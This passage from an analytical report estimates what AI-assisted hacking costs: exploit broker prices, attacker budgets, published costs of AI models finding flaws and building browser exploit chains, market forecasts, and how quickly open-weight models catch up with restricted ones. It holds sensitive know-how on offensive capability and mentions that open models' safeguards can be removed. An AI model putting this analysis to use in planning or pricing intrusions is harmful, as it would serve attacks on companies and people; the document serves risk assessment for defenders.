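Most of that change comes from switching products. For Flash alone, using the advertised price instead of the sale price cuts the number from 19 to 9. For Windows privilege escalation, it raises the number, because Hacking Team paid more than Zerodium was offering. An assessor should therefore decide which exploit the attack needs before choosing between offer and sale prices. An exploit for an edge device may be enough to break into a company's network, and the group can afford several at any of the prices for comparable exploits. Spying on one person's iPhone takes an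 exploit chain, which the group can't afford at any of the brokers' recent offers.

The Flash price is also more than a decade old, and a buyer shouldn't expect to get a current browser exploit for $39,000. There is no reliable way to update the price. Ellis's interactive model estimates a price range for a given target and buyer, but before he corrected it, its ranges included only 9 of 15 documented sales. The largest source of error was confusing offers with completed sales.

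### Which AI abilities would be new

An amateur with $1,000 can already buy most of what a model could supply. Fake login pages, simple malware, and help with known exploits all cost less than that, and so does access to some small companies' networks. The amateur can't afford to hire an experienced person to do the rest of the work, such as exploring the network, gaining higher privileges, and finding something worth stealing. At the salary Google DeepMind assumes, $1,000 pays for half a day. A model that could carry an intrusion from purchased access to stolen data with little guidance would therefore give this attacker a new ability, while one that only wrote better phishing emails would mostly save them money.

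An attacker with $10,000 can buy the parts for several attempts but will probably fail at all of them. A model would help most by raising the success rate. If it doubled the chance of a ransom per attempt from 3.3% to 6.6%, the chance of at least one ransom in ten attempts would rise from 29% to about 50%. The attacker could pay a human expert for advice instead, but advice is one of the expenses that bring a beginner's costs up to $20,000. A model that could find zero-days in edge devices would also give the attacker something they couldn't otherwise afford, since Crowdfense's offers for them start at $50,000. Writing an exploit for a public flaw usually wouldn't, because attackers can often buy one cheaply or get it free.

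A group with $1 million can already buy single exploits and pay skilled staff, so a model that supplied either would mainly save it money. If the model did all the staff's work for free, it would save the group only about $108,000 in wages, but it could greatly increase the number of attacks. Ten people can manage about 100 ransomware attempts in six months, while $1 million would pay for 1,000 at the example's price. If a model did the work and enough access was for sale, the group could attack up to ten times as many companies. Even one browser or phone exploit chain would be new to this group, so a test result showing only that a model "writes working zero-days" doesn't establish whether the group would gain anything it couldn't already buy.

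A government with $10 million can already buy an exploit chain for a phone or rent a finished surveillance service, so a model that produced one chain would duplicate something already on the market. After paying 100 people, the operation has about $7.8 million left, enough for one iPhone chain at Crowdfense's highest offer. If a model could produce chains for $500,000 each (an invented figure), the same money would pay for 15, giving the government a steady supply, with replacements whenever Apple patched a flaw. A criminal group with $10 million can't buy from the established brokers, so even one chain could be a new capability for it.

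## What AI now costs for the same work, and whether market prices follow

Published costs for AI hacking work in 2026 range from about $4 to about $40,000, but they cover different kinds of work. The lowest is for a model locating one flaw that the testers already knew about. The highest is for a researcher and a team of AI agents building a complete attack on Google's Chrome browser. An assessor who needs *C*, the full cost of getting a result with AI, has to choose the figure for the same kind of result and add any costs it leaves out.

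### What a finding costs

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. In one campaign it ran the model 1,000 times for less than $20,000 in total and got several dozen reports of flaws, not working attacks. One run, which cost less than $50, found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

The $50 figure covers only the run that found the bug. Nobody knew beforehand which run that would be, so anyone who wanted the bug had to pay for the other runs too. The average run cost less than $20, so if one run in 1,000 finds the bug, finding it costs up to $20,000 on average.

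But the other runs found flaws as well, so an attacker who would be satisfied with any of them pays much less per flaw. Pesoli and colleagues read "several dozen" as 24 to 48 and divide:

$20,000 ÷ 48 ≈ $417 and $20,000 ÷ 24 ≈ $833

Both figures are upper limits on what Anthropic spent on the model per reported finding. The cost per usable flaw is higher if some findings were duplicates or had no effect on security, and neither figure includes the time people spent checking the findings.

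Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives some idea of how much checking is needed. The model scanned nearly 6,000 source code files in two weeks, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity. Mozilla therefore reviewed about five reports for each vulnerability it accepted, and eight for each high-severity one.

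Anthropic didn't publish what the scan cost. Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 for the model, then add half an hour to two hours of checking per report at $100 to $250 an hour. The checking comes to between $5,600 and $56,000. Adding the two gives a range for each accepted vulnerability:

($5,000 + $5,600) ÷ 22 ≈ $480 to ($20,000 + $56,000) ÷ 22 ≈ $3,450

These inputs are guesses, but they show that checking the reports can easily cost more than running the model. An attacker doesn't need Mozilla's approval but still has to find out which of the 112 reports are real before spending money on an exploit.

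Mozilla later reported that Mythos Preview had identified 271 flaws for a single Firefox release, 180 of them high severity. Mozilla got those results by connecting the model to testing systems it had already built, which run many tests in parallel and remove duplicates. An attacker without such systems would have to build them or accept finding fewer flaws.

### What a working attack costs

Anthropic also tried to get Opus 4.6 to write exploits. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two crude browser exploits, or about $2,000 each. The exploits worked only in a test environment with some security features removed, and Anthropic noted that Firefox's other defenses would have stopped them. The $2,000 figure is therefore not the cost of breaking into a browser with its normal defenses in place.

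Mohan Pedhapati, chief technology officer of the security company Hacktron, got a more useful result from the same model when he used it to attack an outdated copy of Chrome bundled with the chat app Discord. He built the attack around a flaw from a newer version of the browser. According to Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*, the work took a week, $2,283 in model charges and about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time, mostly spent getting the model out of dead ends. The headline figure covers only the model charges. The article puts the total at $6,283, which implies $200 an hour for Pedhapati and makes his labor nearly two-thirds of the cost.

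XBOW, another security company, has published the most demanding result with a known cost. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how XBOW combined three previously unknown Chrome flaws into an attack that runs code on a Windows computer when the user loads a web page. The work took six days in August and used agents running OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. XBOW puts the AI charges at about $40,000. The $250,000 in the headline is the reward Google paid for the report, the highest in its Chrome bounty program.

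One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the chain with the agents. People at XBOW decided which parts of Chrome to attack and which of the agents' results to combine, and they questioned what the agents reported. Google DeepMind's survey of attack costs implies a rate of $2,000 a working day, so six days of Dolan-Gavitt's time would add $12,000 and bring the total to $52,000.

Before language models, such a chain took a team of four about six to nine months, according to *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026). That is 24 to 36 months of one person's work, or $1 million to $1.5 million at the survey's $500,000 salary. On those figures, AI has cut the cost to between a twentieth and a thirtieth of what it was. This overstates the saving for a newcomer, who would also have to pay for what XBOW had already learned. XBOW had been working toward this since January and had spent two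 months on its first Chrome chain.

Crowdfense offers researchers $1.5 million for a full Chrome chain. An OC3 group with $1 million couldn't pay that price, but it could pay $52,000 many times over, so by the price rule the attack is newly affordable. The group would also need someone who could do what Dolan-Gavitt did, and such a person may be harder to find than the money. An OC2 attacker with $10,000 couldn't cover even the AI charges.

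*Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude has also built exploit chains, in controlled tests against Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux.

Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site, reports a far lower cost for Chrome, but it is a weak source because AI agents write its articles and no person reads them before publication. It says that, according to Anthropic, a light version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Comparing that figure with XBOW's $40,000 would require knowing whether the flaws were new, which defenses the attack got past and how many attempts had failed.

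### Tests that start from a known flaw

Two security vendors have published costs below $50 for work on software as well defended as Chrome. Both sell to defenders, so they benefit if attacks look cheap, and both had an AI model work on a flaw they already knew about.

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test repeated with seven generally available models. The test was to find a critical zero-day in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best model from eight months earlier ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

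This work produced a finding but no exploit. Pesoli and colleagues argue that rediscovering a known flaw is useful for checking that a system still works, but doesn't measure discovery, because someone has already narrowed the search. An attacker starting from nothing doesn't know that a critical flaw is there. Like the $50 figure for the earlier bug, the $4.24 may also leave out failed runs. If only one run in ten succeeded, the real cost would be about $42.

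Xint's figures are better evidence of the trend because they track the cost of the same task, which fell by 90% between July and September. The rate could still be misleading because it comes from a single flaw, and a new model may happen to be good at that kind of code.

Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on hundreds of already patched flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. The model was given the software maker's public advisory and the patch, which showed where each flaw was. It produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 of them. The median cost was $25.42 and the lowest was $6.36. In one $48.65 run, it gained higher privileges on a Linux machine.

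Anyday doesn't report how many of the 200 went beyond a crash, and a crash may be worth nothing to an attacker. It also doesn't give the exact number of attempts. If half the attempts failed at the same cost, each success would cost about $51, counting the failures.

Even so, this is the AI result that matters most for attackers with little money. Exploits for public flaws are often cheap or free, but 80% of the working exploits in Anyday's test had no public equivalent. An OC1 amateur with $1,000 could pay for 39 attempts at the median cost, but would need to be able to tell useful results from useless ones.

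| Test | What the model produced | Published cost | Where the model started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview campaign | Several dozen findings | Under $20,000, or at most $417 to $833 each | No known flaw |
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox | Two crude exploits | About $4,000, or $2,000 each | Firefox with some defenses removed |
| Opus 4.6 on outdated Chrome | One exploit chain | $2,283, plus 20 hours of help | A chosen target and a known flaw |
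| XBOW | One full chain from three unknown flaws | About $40,000, plus a researcher's six days | Parts of Chrome that researchers chose |
| Xint | One finding | $4.24 | Pointed at the flaw |
| Anyday Security | Over 200 crashes or n-day exploits | Median $25.42 | The advisory and the patch |

XBOW's chain cost roughly 50 to 100 times as much as a finding from the Mythos Preview campaign. An assessor who used the cost per finding as the cost of an attack would underestimate *C* by about that factor.

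### Two forecasts for the exploit market

A broker could keep offering $1.5 million for a Chrome exploit chain while a capable group built its own for $52,000, and an assessor who watched only the broker's price list would see no change.

Pesoli and colleagues expect the market to split. They expect unchecked reports of possible flaws to become cheap because anyone can generate them. Defenders would pay more for reports that come with proof, tests and a fix, because these save them work. Reliable exploit chains would stay expensive because their buyers pay for stealth, exclusivity and delivery at the right moment, which a cheap finding doesn't provide.

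The first part of that forecast is easy to accept, but the part about chains is less certain because their prices also depend on how few people can build them. Pesoli and colleagues wrote in May 2026, when the public evidence consisted mostly of crude exploits. Three months later, XBOW built its chain from interchangeable parts, with spares ready. If many teams learn to build chains this way, sellers will have to compete.

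Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, a security firm, expects AI to make exploits less durable. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) defines a half-day as an exploit that is technically still a zero-day, because the software's maker doesn't yet know about the flaw. But AI models examine the software so heavily that someone else may soon find the flaw, so buyers must assume the exploit will have a short life. The most popular products are the most exposed, because AI companies have hired many of the best offensive researchers and are likely to train their models on the same targets.

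Buyers of zero-days have traditionally assumed that only they and the seller know about the flaw. d'Antoine argues that this assumption is no longer safe. A rival may find the same exploit independently, and a researcher who uses another company's model to find a flaw may reveal it in the process. Some buyers may also decide that they can produce exploits themselves and stop buying. She expects the market to swing quickly between too many exploits and too few.

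If an exploit chain stops working sooner, that can cancel much of the saving from cheaper production. Suppose a $1.5 million chain lasts two years and a $52,000 chain lasts one month (both lifetimes are invented). The first costs $62,500 per month of access and the second costs $52,000, so an intelligence service that needs continuous access saves little. A ransomware gang that plans to attack hundreds of companies in a week doesn't need the exploit to work the following month, so it keeps nearly the whole saving.

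XBOW, for example, had to replace one of the flaws in its exploit chain after learning that Google already knew about it. A buyer who had paid for exclusive use of that flaw would have owned an exploit that Google was about to disable.

### What has happened to prices

The broker offers of 2026 don't yet show whether AI has lowered prices. In the desktop price list it had online in April, Crowdfense offered $1.5 million for a Chrome chain. In 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues, it offered up to $3 million for Chrome, but that maximum may have been for phones, so the two figures may not be comparable. The April list also predates XBOW's chain and Xint's cheapest result, so it can't show whether either of them affected prices.

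Shorter lives could lower what sellers receive without changing the advertised price, because buyers often pay in instalments that stop if the exploit does. In the earlier example of Peter Williams's last contract, a 20% chance of failure before each later payment left the seller expecting $444,000 of the promised $500,000. If AI raised that chance to 50%, the expected total would fall to $375,000:

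$300,000 + 0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5² × $100,000 = $375,000

The contract price would still be $500,000, so an assessor looking for the effect of AI should ask about payment terms and guarantees as well as the price.

Bug bounties are easier to follow because companies publish their rules. In August 2025 Google paid $250,000, its top Chrome reward, for a single flaw that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox (Paganini, 2025, *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward*). The top reward was still $250,000 when Google paid XBOW in 2026, under rules introduced that April, but XBOW submitted a full chain of three flaws.

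One award from each year is weak evidence, but the two awards fit the split forecast, in which the top price holds while the buyer gets more for it. XBOW's award was the first of its kind under the new rules, so few people can have been submitting full chains that qualified. Google's total spending on bounties was rising before the change. The company paid more than $17 million across its programs in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024.

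By the estimate above, XBOW's six-day project earned almost $200,000 more than it cost. Crowdfense would have offered six times the reward, but if a legal bounty pays this well, some researchers who might have sold to a broker will report their flaws instead. Google then fixes those flaws, which shortens the useful life of any exploits that brokers' customers hold for them. Falling production costs can therefore bring about what d'Antoine forecast, through the bounty programs.

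### What has happened to exploitation

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a study by its Threat Intelligence Group, did not find the large increase in zero-day use that would be expected if AI were supplying the market with many cheap new exploits. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the study. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18.

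Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly writing exploits for dangerous flaws that have already been disclosed, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". It suggests that criminals may find it easier to have AI work out what a patch fixed, by comparing the old and new versions of the program, than to look for unknown flaws. In Anyday's test, much the same work cost a median of $25.

Hacktron's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software without human help, and the flaw was then disclosed in the usual way. Within four days Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and within seven days five more. None of them needed to buy a zero-day, because they could learn where the flaw was from the disclosure.

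The doubling of disclosures also fits the half-day argument. If the monthly chance that someone else finds a given flaw doubles too, an exploit's expected life falls by half. But Greig notes that many of the disclosures came from a few vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, so the lives of iPhone and Chrome exploits may have changed much less, or changed for other reasons.

The extra flaws are not all trivial. Kovacs (2026) says in *Google*, another news report on the study, that flaws found by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely.

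The security firm VulnCheck tracks what share of vulnerabilities attackers use. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the share was still near 1.4% in mid-November, when the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. At 1.4% of each year's total, attackers used about 1,400 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025, so their use has roughly kept pace with the supply.

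VulnCheck's figures for 2025 also show that a lack of exploits does not usually hold attackers back. Pesoli and colleagues report that the firm tracked exploits for more than 10,000 of that year's vulnerabilities, but by December attackers had used only about 1% of all the year's vulnerabilities, or fewer than 500. At least 95% of the vulnerabilities with an exploit therefore had no confirmed attack. Some attacks go unnoticed, and some of the exploits were AI-generated code that may not have worked, but thousands of available exploits still seem to have gone unused.

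This supports Saxe's point in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. If so, cheap exploits alone would change less than their cost suggests. Saxe expects a bigger effect from agents that help with many tasks at once, with one person supervising several agents as they break into networks and move through them.

Criminals have started to build zero-days with AI. In the first confirmed case, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May, a group used AI to write an exploit that gets past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but its mistakes probably hindered the plan, and Google warned the tool's maker. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) was describing a shift toward autonomous attacks.

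### How long restricted access holds capability back

When a company restricts its best model, an attacker without access has to wait for someone to release an equally capable one. Open-weight models matter most, because anyone can run them privately and remove their safeguards. The October estimate of how far they lag comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

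Government testers have measured similar or shorter gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, including GLM-5.2, matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

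Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a restricted model. Five months after its announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in drawing attention to the risk, but Z.ai's own actions also suggest the risk is real. It held back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

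Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders about five months. In that time, Fasano and colleagues say, trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Whether that was long enough depends on how fast organizations install the fixes. Verizon reports a median of 43 days, less than a third of that time. But organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws on their systems, and extra time does little for organizations that never patch.

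The delay also roughly limits how long a half-day stays useful. If a researcher uses a restricted model to find a flaw, anyone running an open model should be able to find the same flaw about half a year later. A buyer who expects two years of use from such an exploit is probably paying too much.

Open models can also make an existing capability cheaper to use. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models. If an open model could repeat XBOW's work at half the cost, the AI charges would be about $20,000, still twice an OC2 attacker's budget. A further fall like the one in Xint's test would bring them to $2,000.

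Lawfare argues that efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors will ultimately fail, and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. A delay of five or six months can still help by giving defenders time to secure those systems.

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model, according to Blanco. But a month is a short time to plan, carry out and detect an attack, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.
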